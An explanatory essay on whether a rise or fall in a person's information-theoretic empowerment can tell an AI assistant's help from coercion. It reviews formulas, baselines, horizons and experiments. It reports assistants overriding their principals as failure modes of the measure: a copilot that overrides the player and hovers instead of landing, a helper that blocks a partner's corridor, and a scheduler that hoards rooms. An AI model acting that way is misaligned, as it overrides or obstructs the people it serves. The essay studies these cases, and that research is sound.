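# Change in the influenced agent's empowerment as a test of helping versus coercing

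## What is empowerment, and how might it separate help from coercion?

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions could affect its own future. Researchers in artificial life introduced it in 2005, and people who work on robots and AI assistants have since used it to describe how a machine affects the people around it. Someone who can walk through several doors has more empowerment than someone in a locked cell, regardless of what either person wants.

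That suggests a simple way to judge influence, the empowerment test, which compares a person's empowerment with and without the influence. The test classes the influence as help if it raises the person's empowerment and as coercion if it lowers it. It is appealing because it requires only an account of what the person can bring about, not a theory of what is good for people or a guess about what that person wants. Whether the test works depends a good deal on what the measure of empowerment includes.

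### The measure

An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot, a bacterium, or a video game character. At each step, the agent takes an action and the world moves from one state to another, possibly with some chance involved. The horizon is the number of steps after which we look at the result. With a horizon of five, the agent takes five actions in a row and only the final state counts.

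Now picture an observer who sees that end state and tries to work out what the agent did. If every sequence of actions leads to the same place, the observer learns nothing. If one sequence leads to the kitchen and another to the garden, then finding the agent in the garden settles the question. Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the uncertainty about the end state before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows them:

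$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

*A* stands for the actions, *S* for the end state, and *H* for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. A door that someone never uses carries no information about them, even if they could use it at any time. To measure what the agent *could* do, one has to search over all the ways of mixing the available action sequences and keep the largest value. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity: the most information that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line to a receiver. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as the message, its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives, and the world in between as the line. Du,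 Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the result like this, for a starting state *s* and a horizon of *T* steps:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid s)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

The *p* under the "max" is a probability distribution over action sequences. It is a device for the calculation, and nobody has to behave that way. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a cliff to make the point: an agent that seeks empowerment may like to stand where it could jump off, but it will not jump, because at the bottom it could do very little. (Some later work drops the maximum and measures the information that actions carry when the agent behaves as it actually does, which is called effective empowerment.)

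If each action sequence has one certain result, the formula simplifies to log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the derivation in their survey *Empowerment*. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the end state, so the second term of the mutual information is zero and only the entropy of the end state remains. That entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those with equal probability. The entropy is then log₂ *N*, so each additional bit of empowerment means twice as many reachable outcomes.

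*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows how measuring empowerment differs from counting actions. In its example, an agent on an endless grid can step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 different action sequences, but these end in only 61 cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises its empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now also controls where the box ends up. This holds only if the agent's sensors register the box. Otherwise, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

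So "reachable outcomes" always means outcomes that the agent can tell apart, as Klyubin and his co-authors intended. In their other paper, they remark that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive its effect. If a robot has to work out a human's empowerment, somebody must decide which differences the human perceives. Salge and Polani point out that this choice determines which of the human's abilities the robot will protect.

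### Some doors, and a lock that sticks

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person in a room where a robot operates the four doors. Door A is too small for the person. Doors C and D lead to the same place, and door B leads to a different one. Du and colleagues give no bit values, but we can calculate them with the deterministic formula if we count only where the person ends up.

With all the doors shut, the only possible outcome is staying in the room, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Opening B and C allows three outcomes (the room, the place behind B and the place behind C), which raises it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A as well adds nothing because the person does not fit through it, and opening D adds nothing because it leads to a place they can already reach. A robot that opens every door therefore does no better than one that opens only B and C. A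 robot that tries to infer the person's goal can do worse. In the same picture, one such robot wrongly infers that the person wants B when they want C. If it then opened only B, the person would have 1 bit of empowerment and could not reach the place behind C.

So far, empowerment has been the logarithm of the number of options, but this no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. Klyubin and colleagues argued that counting an agent's possible actions is not enough, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Door D is an example of the first. A single door with a faulty lock is an example of the second. If the person turns the key, the door opens half the time, and if they leave the key alone, the door stays shut.

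Both outcomes are still reachable, so a plain count gives two options, or 1 bit, but the person's empowerment is only about a third of that. Suppose the person turns the key with probability *q*. The door then opens with probability *q*/2, and knowing that the person turned the key still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it opens. The mutual information is therefore H(*q*/2) − *q*. This is 0.31 bits at *q* = 0.5 and reaches its maximum at *q* = 2/5, where it is H(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. If the lock were repaired, the person's empowerment would be the full 1 bit.

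The horizon matters here too. If the person has time for two tries, and the door stays open once it has opened, turning the key twice works three times out of four and the person has 0.56 bits of empowerment. Three tries give 0.72 bits, and ten give 0.99. So the same broken lock greatly reduces the empowerment of someone in a hurry but hardly affects someone who has time to keep trying.

How much a door adds to empowerment also depends on how reliable the other doors are. If C jams half the time in the earlier room with B and C open, the person's empowerment drops from 1.58 to 1.17 bits. Door D, which was useless before, is now a dependable way to the place C leads to, and opening it brings empowerment back to 1.58 bits.

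This lets the measure detect some influence that a list of options would miss. Someone can weaken a person's position without removing anything from the list, by making the person's actions have less effect on what happens. In the extreme case, guards move a prisoner between two cells as they please. The prisoner spends time in both cells, but the prisoner's actions have no effect on which one, so the prisoner's empowerment is zero. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for preferring an information-based measure to measures of reachability. A state may remain reachable only because other agents or outside forces bring it about, and a measure of reachability alone would then show no change.

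### Two claims in one test

Call the agent whose conduct is in question the influencer, and the agent whose options or choices it affects the influenced agent. The empowerment test then makes two claims. One is that if the influencer's conduct raises the influenced agent's empowerment, it helps that agent. The other is that if the conduct lowers the influenced agent's empowerment, it coerces that agent. ("Raises" and "lowers" need something to compare with, usually another way the influencer might have behaved, known as a reference policy.)

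The claim that links rises in empowerment to help and the claim that links falls to coercion need separate support. A robot that opens doors for people may be a good helper, but that would not be evidence that everyone who shuts a door is a coercer. Each claim can also fail in two ways. Empowerment might rise without the agent being helped, or the agent might be helped without any rise, and the same applies to falls and coercion.

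To *help* someone, in the ordinary sense, is to make it easier for them to get what they want or need. To *coerce* someone is to get them to act by force, or by threatening to make the alternatives worse. Accounts differ on the details. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) follows the philosopher Allen Wood's 2014 formulation, in which a coerced person either did not choose what they did or did it because they had "no acceptable alternative". To *manipulate* someone is to influence them by distorting how they decide, and to *deceive* them is to do this through a false belief. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes coercion, which is overt, from manipulation, which relies on covert tactics.

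Wood's phrase "no *acceptable* alternative" shows why the second claim is appealing and where it looks weak. Coercion has to do with a person's alternatives, so measuring them seems a natural way to look for it. But the formula doesn't rank outcomes by acceptability. A garden and a pit full of snakes count as two outcomes, which together give one bit. Coercion also aims to get someone to do something, and the formula has no variable for the influencer's goal.

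Empowerment also misses part of what help means, because help depends on what people want or need and empowerment measures neither. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe empowerment as the influence a person could exercise, and note that it leaves out goals entirely. This omission can be seen as the measure's main attraction or its main problem, and to some extent it is both.

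Manipulation and deception don't obviously fit this test, because they affect how a person chooses, while the empowerment formula takes a maximum over every possible way of choosing. The test also doesn't cover influence that leaves empowerment unchanged.

### Who has claimed what

The two claims appeared separately, and no researcher in this line of work asserts both. Empowerment was not originally an idea about how agents treat one another.

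In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues asked how a creature could know what to do when evolution gives it so little feedback, most of it through death. They suggested that living things might use a general-purpose guide that doesn't depend on a particular goal. A bacterium does well to seek sugar, a chimpanzee to seek status and a person to seek money, and an Othello player does well to keep many moves available. In each case, the agent can do more later. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". This is conditional advice to an agent about its own future, not a standard for judging anyone else's conduct.

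The 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues still considers only a single agent, although one of its opening questions is whether you would rather be imprisoned or free. It equates zero empowerment with the agent's death, at least as far as the measure is concerned.

In 2017, Salge and Polani extended the idea to other people. They proposed that a robot should choose actions that maintain or raise the empowerment of the *human* next to it, as a rough stand-in for the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. In one of their simulations, a laser beam keeps a person from passing but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, so a robot that follows the rule would stand there, but only when the person was close enough to the beam to get past. The person's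 empowerment falls when the robot stands right beside them, because it gets in their way.

Salge and Polani make a similar distinction between helping and coercing, but they describe a robot that lowers someone's empowerment as hindering or harming that person and don't mention coercion. They also say that their rules are not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour, and they warn that a robot with a short horizon will miss things that are unwelcome now but beneficial later.

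Du and colleagues are the clearest advocates of the first claim, and they built assistants on it in 2020. They argue that a person who can reach more places can more easily reach the one they want, so a machine can help without knowing which one that is. They set out to build assistants that would, for example, move heavy objects blocking a hallway so that a person could walk down it, rather than carry the person. But they found that when the machine can infer the person's goal accurately, it does better to act on that goal than to raise empowerment.

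Yang and colleagues come closest to the second claim. They studied how an assistant built for one person affects a bystander, and they call a fall in the bystander's empowerment *disempowerment*, which they stress can happen without the assistant intending to interfere. In one of their examples, a scheduling program keeps booking the good meeting rooms for a manager, until the rest of the team has trouble finding anywhere to meet. Saying that the program disempowers the team is much weaker than saying that it coerces them, and Yang and colleagues give no argument for the stronger claim.

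## How is the change calculated, and compared with what?

To find out whether an assistant disempowers a bystander, Yang and colleagues run the same simulated world twice, once with the assistant they have trained and once with a different assistant in its place, and subtract one result from the other. The empowerment test needs the same kind of subtraction. If *A* is the influencer and *B* the influenced agent, the change in *B*'s empowerment from a state *s* is

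$$\Delta_B(s) = \mathcal{E}_B(s;\pi_A) - \mathcal{E}_B(s;\pi_A^{\text{ref}})$$

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The influencer's actual policy is π_A, and the reference policy is π_A^ref. A positive change in the influenced agent's empowerment counts as help, and a negative change counts as coercion.

The influencer's policy matters because the influencer is part of what lies between *B*'s actions and their results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle this by averaging over what the influencer, in their case a robot, might do:

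$$p_{\pi_A}(s' \mid s, a_B) = \sum_{a_A} \pi_A(a_A \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_B, a_A)$$

*P* gives the probability of each next state *s′* after both have acted. The left-hand side describes the world as *B* experiences it, including the robot's behavior. A robot that randomly holds a door shut half the time therefore reduces a person's empowerment as much as a lock that sticks half the time.

Yang and colleagues put the two terms the other way round in their Definition 3.1, so that a loss comes out positive:

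$$D_B = J(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi_A), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[E_B^H(S_0;\pi) + \gamma\, E_B^H(S_1;\pi) + \gamma^2 E_B^H(S_2;\pi) + \cdots\right]$$

*D_B* is the bystander's disempowerment. If it is above zero, the assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference. *J* is a running total, calculated the same way for either policy. *S_t* is the state at step *t*, and *E^H* is the bystander's empowerment from that state with a horizon of *H* steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes.

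The total covers all the states that the assistant's conduct leads the bystander into, whereas Δ is calculated by looking ahead from a single state. If an assistant slowly boxes the bystander into a corner, Δ with a short horizon could show no change at the start while the total shows a large loss. The bystander's way of acting is also held fixed in both runs, so the bystander never learns to walk around an assistant that keeps getting in the way.

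### What people could do and what they do

The *E* in Yang and colleagues' definition is not the channel capacity but effective empowerment, which has no maximum in it and depends on how everyone actually behaves:

$$E_B^H(s;\pi_A) = I(A^B_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the capacity "potential" empowerment and complain that people sometimes conflate it with effective empowerment. In their example, a hiker who stays on a mountain peak, with trails going down on every side, has a lot of potential empowerment. Effective empowerment comes from taking different trails. It can never exceed potential empowerment, which is the maximum over possible ways of behaving, including the hiker's actual behavior.

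This matters a good deal for the test. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no information, since an observer who knows the goal can predict every step. For example, a person who always walks straight home by the same street has zero effective empowerment on that walk. It is still zero after somebody bricks up every other street, although the capacity would drop.

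The reason to use effective empowerment anyway is mostly practical. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train assistants to raise it because they can observe only how people behave, not the best that people could do. They say that earlier work, including Du and colleagues' method AvE, instead uses the highest achievable value. Yang and colleagues, however, cite AvE as a source for the *effective* version.

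AvE's equation defines empowerment as a capacity, but its experiments calculate other quantities. In a gridworld (a simulated floor of squares), Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. This approximates the capacity when each action has only one possible result. For a moon-landing video game with human players, they used the variance of the sampled end states, which is quicker to compute but measures spread. Someone who can reach only positions 0 and 10 has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can reach every whole number from 1 to 10 has 3.32 bits. If each person's reachable positions are equally likely, the variances are 25 and 8.25. Du and colleagues present the variance as a coarse proxy, and assistance based on it helped their players.

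Yang and colleagues' published algorithm also differs from their definition. To score a state, it has the bystander try each possible first action equally often, then moves everyone at random for the remaining steps, apparently including the assistant, and records where the bystander ends up. If so, the assistant's learned policy affects the score only through the states it has already brought about. For example, a box in the bystander's way lowers the score, but the assistant's habit of stepping in front of the bystander lowers it only once the assistant is standing there.

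### Taking actions away

If someone takes away some of an agent's own actions and changes nothing else, the agent's capacity cannot go up. To prove this, call the original set of action sequences 𝒜 and the smaller set 𝒜′. "Nothing else" means that each remaining sequence leads to the same outcomes as before, with the same probabilities. Any way of mixing the sequences in 𝒜′ is then also a way of mixing those in 𝒜, with zero probability on the missing ones, and it carries exactly as much information. The search over 𝒜 therefore includes everything in the search over 𝒜′:

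$$\max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}'} I(A;S) \;\le\; \max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}} I(A;S)$$

By the same argument, adding actions can never lower the capacity. The capacity stays the same if the added actions are redundant, like a second door to the same place. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a paper on what makes something an agent, defines a restricted capacity called "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that an agent's starting budget covers. Reducing that budget can lower feasible empowerment but never raise it.

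So a test that uses capacity can never classify purely removing actions as help, or purely adding them as coercion, whatever the actions are. But the proof covers only a single starting state. A restriction can raise a running total like *J* by keeping someone out of states where they could do very little.

The rule fails for effective empowerment even in a single state. If a remote control has 20 buttons, of which one turns on a light and 19 do nothing, someone who presses all of them equally often has 0.29 bits of effective empowerment. Removing 18 of the dead buttons raises this to 1 bit, although the person can do exactly what they could before. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes the actions. For duplicate actions, this objection applies to effective empowerment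 but not to the capacity.

### Four references

Researchers have argued about reference policies mostly in work on side effects, the damage a robot does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. The usual remedy is to penalize the robot for departing from a baseline, the state that the reference policy leads to.

The simplest baseline is the state before the influence. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored. With two of the three measures of damage they tried, the robot learned to take the dish off the belt. In the empowerment test, using this baseline would mean attributing to the influencer any loss that happens by itself.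 For example, if the last bus leaves at midnight and you lose the option of taking it, anyone with you at the time would be counted as having disempowered you.

One can instead compare with a world where the influencer never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot leaves it alone. But in another simulation, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several of the penalties, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Similarly, someone who frees you and then locks you up again counts as neutral if you would have been locked up anyway.

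Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes the reason to put the vase back. The comparison also requires a forecast, because harm can be delayed. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it will break even if the robot does nothing, so a comparison made at that moment misses the harm. The remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the robot takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that step on.

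Even then, the baseline can create the wrong incentives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The forecast penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no reason to close it. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that neither kind of inaction is a suitable baseline, since we want the robot to close the door but don't want it to put the vase back. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that undoing an old change can do serious harm, because other people may have made decisions based on it.

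Doing nothing can be harmful. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. A driver who locks the doors and refuses to stop could therefore still leave the passengers with more empowerment than if the driver had let go of the wheel. The more someone depends on an influencer from moment to moment, the better the influencer looks on a stepwise comparison.

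Yang and colleagues use a fourth reference, an assistant that picks its actions uniformly at random. They say only that they chose it empirically. This reference can give a different result from an assistant that does nothing. In one of their layouts, a box traps the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there although it could move it. They call this disempowerment by omission. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no empowerment, because that assistant would have left the box there too.

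### A door and a fee

The choice of reference can change the test's verdict on the same act. Suppose Ann is in a room with one coin in her pocket. She can stay, go out to the street, or go out and spend the coin on a bus across town. If we count only where she ends up, she has three possible outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ben locks the door, which leaves her with one outcome and 0 bits. Then he offers to open it for a coin. Now she can stay, or pay and go out to the street with no bus fare, so she has two outcomes and 1 bit.

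| Compared with | Ann's empowerment in that case | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state before Ben locked the door | 1.58 bits | −0.58 | coercion |
| Ben never doing anything | 1.58 bits | −0.58 | coercion |
| Ben doing nothing from now on | 0 bits | +1 | help |
| Ben locking the door or not at random | 0.58 bits | +0.42 | help |

(In the last row, Ben locks the door half the time, just as Ann tries the handle, and never offers to open it.)

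The first two rows agree only because the door would otherwise have stayed open. If the door had been about to jam by itself, she would have had 0 bits without Ben, and the second row would also read +1 and "help".

The arithmetic in the third row is correct, because once the door is locked, the offer does give Ann something she lacked. But Ben is the reason she lacked it, and a comparison that starts after the locking leaves that out. One could judge the locking and the offer together, but would then have to decide where an influence begins, which the formula doesn't specify. None of the four references depends on what Ben owes Ann, which matters to moral accounts of threats. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that their baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, and leave the question of how to choose it to others.

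### Still reachable, but not by you

The side-effect measures also differ from empowerment in what they subtract. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the current state *c* with the baseline state *b*, one possible state *s* at a time:

$$d(c; b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; R(b; s) - R(c; s)\big)$$

*R*(*x*; *s*) is how easily the robot can get from *x* to *s*. It is 1 if the robot is already there and shrinks with the number of steps needed. The "max" excludes gains, and dividing by *N*, the number of states, gives the average loss. Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility, is instead based on how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals, and it penalises gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility with a penalty that adjusts as the system runs. Both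 measures are about what the *robot* could do later, so judging influence on a person would require calculating them for that person.

Suppose we calculate the change in empowerment for a passenger using a lift in a two-storey building. At first the passenger presses the button, and their empowerment over one step is 1 bit. Then an attendant takes over and picks a floor at random every minute. The passenger's empowerment falls to 0, the same as for the prisoner whom guards move between cells.

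They can still reach the other floor eventually, so a measure that asks only whether they can ever get there shows no change. With a discount of 0.99 per step, which Krakovna and colleagues used in some of their experiments, the reachability of the other floor falls from 0.99 to 0.98, only because the wait is longer. Yang and colleagues' claim that measures of reachability would show no change in such cases is therefore slightly too strong for the discounted version.

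Relative reachability is better than empowerment at detecting when one option replaces another. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline, which is close to the second half of the empowerment test, applied to the robot itself. They objected that empowerment can stay the same if one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable. A robot that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, and so destroyed the vase, might receive no penalty. Relative reachability would detect the loss because it depends on *which* states the robot can reach, while empowerment depends only on how many there are and how reliably the robot can choose among them.

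### How far ahead to look

Even with the reference settled, whether an action counts as helping or coercing can depend on the horizon. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a locked room whose walls are a step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 squares, the agent can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. Some losses show at every horizon. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example of a world with three states, one of which has no way out. An agent in that state has zero empowerment at any horizon.

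Most losses are less final. Suppose a town closes the footbridge to an island for five days to extend it to the far shore. Over three days, a resident who would otherwise have had two places to go has only one, and the change is −1 bit. Over ten days, the resident has three places instead of two, and the change is +0.58 bits. Now suppose a ferry to the island and the far shore will start running next spring in any case. Over a year, the change is zero. Under the test, the same building work would count as coercion, help or neither, depending on the time horizon we have to pick.

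*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) proposes adding up the empowerment at many horizons instead of picking one, with the weight multiplied by a factor λ below 1 for each extra step. This avoids the flat values that Salge and colleagues describe, but the result then depends on the choice of λ. With a step of one day, closing the bridge is a net loss at λ = 0.9 and a net gain at λ = 0.95.

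## Does raising a person's empowerment help them?

In several experiments relevant to the first half of the empowerment test, researchers have a machine try to raise a person's empowerment without information about that person's goal, then check whether the person does better as a result. Du and colleagues started this line of work in 2020, first with a simulated person and then with real people.

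### A person boxed in

In Du and colleagues' gridworld, a simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but heavy blocks stand in the way. Only a robot can move the blocks, and it can see the blocks and the person but not the goal. In one layout, the person starts at the centre of the grid with a block on each side. The team ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

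| What the robot did | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred it with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The robots that inferred the goal failed when they guessed badly and pushed a block onto the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot no new information, so nothing changed until time ran out. A robot that raises empowerment doesn't need to guess the goal, and it would have moved that block away because it restricted the person's movement. However, the person took almost twice as many steps with this robot as with one that chose between two candidate goals, one of them right.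 Raising empowerment had less advantage over inferring the goal when the person started in a corner behind two blocks, because even the robot that considered every square a possible goal succeeded in 90% of trials.

The set-up favours empowerment in two ways. The person cannot tell the robot what they want, as most people could. The goals are also random, and counting reachable places works best when a person is equally likely to want any of them. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the person's goal is *s*, and *K* is the set of places they can reach, then

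$$P(\text{the person can reach their goal}) = \sum_{s \in K} p(s)$$

With *N* equally likely goals, this chance is the number of places in *K* divided by *N*, so it always rises as more places become reachable.

When a person wants some outcomes more often than others, a robot can increase the number of outcomes they can reach while lowering their chance of getting what they want. Suppose someone wants to go to the garden on 80% of days and to the kitchen on 14%, and wants something from each of three cupboards on 2%. At first they can reach only the garden and the kitchen, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment and a 94% chance of getting what they want. A robot then blocks the garden and unlocks the cupboards. They can now reach four outcomes, which gives them 2 bits, but their chance has dropped to 20%. If all five goals had been equally likely, the same change would have raised their chance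 from 40% to 80%, but it would count as help under the empowerment test in both cases.

If the robot only adds places, the sum can't fall. So for a person who chooses well and can reach whatever is in *K*, extra options do no harm in this simple model, though they don't help if *p*(*s*) is zero for every place the robot has added.

### The copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues' study with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. Each player shared the controls with a copilot, a program that could change the player's inputs. The copilot received a reward when the craft landed at the right site, but it had no access to the site's location. One version also received a bonus for the player's empowerment, which Du and colleagues estimated from the spread of ten simulated futures.

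Twenty people played 50 games with each version, in varying order and without knowing how the versions differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus had made parts of the task easier. So the bonus helped, at least when combined with a reward for landing. The study didn't test a copilot rewarded only for empowerment.

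It is less clear whether the players felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 4.7 for having sufficient control with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value for that difference was 0.025, but this was one of seven such questions, so there was a fair chance that at least one would come out below 0.05 by luck. After Du and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value was 0.175. The players' comments were also mixed. The copilot made the craft slower and steadier but left them with less control of the left and right thrusters. Most of them found this a good trade.

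Du and colleagues also tested the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different flaw. The bonus helped most with a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, raising its landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. The rate barely changed for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it). This fits the idea that the copilot mainly steadied the craft, which helps a lot when a pilot makes random mistakes.

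Du and colleagues had to keep the bonus small. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover in the air. A craft can reach many places from the air but none once it has landed, so landing removes nearly all the empowerment the formula measures, even though it is the player's only goal.

The same conflict can arise whenever reaching a goal removes other options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers don't want an assistant to obstruct that choice. In Lunar Lander, the reward for landing limited the effect of the empowerment bonus, but the empowerment test has no comparable limit, so it would class a copilot that kept the lander hovering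 as helpful even while the player wanted to land.

### Blocking a corridor

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained one artificial agent, the helper, to give another, the leader, as much choice as possible. They tried three measures of choice: the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of those states, and the entropy of the leader's next action. The last takes the least computation, but it ignores everything beyond the next step.

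They tested their helpers on a gridworld with a door, a food-gathering game, and a game of tag in which the helper could protect the leader from pursuers. The helpers did about as well as agents trained specifically to cooperate, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that giving others more choice can be useful in tasks other than moving blocks.

With a short horizon, however, the helper blocked the corridor to the leader's goal. Presumably an agent in a corridor can reach few places in the next few steps, so the helper could keep the leader's count high by keeping it out. Judged by the count alone, the leader was doing well. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on their two gridworld tests, and it passed both only when the horizon was two steps. The right horizon therefore seems to depend on the measure as well as the map, and the experimenters could check it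 in these tests only because they knew where the leader wanted to go.

### What a theorem can promise

Du and colleagues' method works by sampling possible futures, which becomes unreliable in more complicated worlds. Myers and colleagues replaced the sampling with a learned estimate. They train one model to predict which states will follow from the person's current action, and another to predict the same without knowing the action. The assistant's reward is how much the action improves the prediction:

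$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the person's action and *s⁺* is a later state. The average of this quantity is the effective empowerment of a single action. The assistant learns to make this average large now and in the states that follow.

In the gridworld with two blocks, this assistant eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' assistant but took longer to learn. With more blocks (up to ten), it did much better, and the older method did worse than a robot that acted at random. The differences were even larger in one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players have to pass ingredients and dishes to each other. In a cramped kitchen, with a simulated partner that had learned to copy human play, the new assistant scored 91, a random one scored 69, and one that used the older method scored 5. An assistant can only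 raise an *estimate* of someone's empowerment, and acting on a poor estimate can apparently be worse than acting at random. All the people in these experiments were simulated.

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that links effective empowerment to reward. It assumes a person who usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where *Q* is the reward the person can expect after taking it. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more and more reliably. Under some further assumptions, the theorem says that

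$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \mathcal{J}_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$$

𝓔 is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time and discounted by a factor of γ per step. 𝓙 is their reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. The number *e* is about 2.718.

The proof of the bound has two main steps. The first is that, over a very long time, where someone ends up depends on their goal and hardly at all on any single action, so an action now can carry no more information about the distant future than it carries about that goal. The second step limits how much it carries about the goal. If all actions were worth the same to the person, they would choose at random, and their choices would reveal nothing about their goal. Their choices can reveal a lot only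 if some actions are worth much more to them than others, which requires that there be reward to gain.

Each assumption leaves out a good deal:

- The horizon has to be long, meaning that γ is close enough to 1. The theorem doesn't give a figure. In the gridworld, Myers and colleagues' standard assistant used 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the next ten steps or so. This assumption excludes anyone in a hurry, such as a patient who needs to get to hospital tonight.
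- The person's possible goals have to be spread evenly over all the states. This excludes people who mostly want a few things, like the person with the garden, and it excludes outcomes that everyone wants to avoid. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. The assistant would then need to know something about people's goals after all.
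- Every state has to remain reachable, which excludes deaths, broken vases and missed deadlines. Those are often the cases in which someone most needs help.

The theorem also assumes that reward depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover a person who wants to climb a mountain and would get nothing out of a helicopter ride to the top.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the person's average reward, and raising the bound doesn't necessarily raise the reward. For example, when β = *e*, the bound is √𝓔. Suppose a person has an effective empowerment of 0.04, which gives a bound of 0.2, and an average reward of 0.6. An assistant raises their empowerment to 0.09, and their reward falls to 0.4. The bound has risen to 0.3 and the theorem still holds, but the person is worse off. The theorem therefore supports treating high empowerment as a sign that someone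 is doing at least tolerably well, but it doesn't establish that a *rise* in empowerment helps them, as the empowerment test requires.

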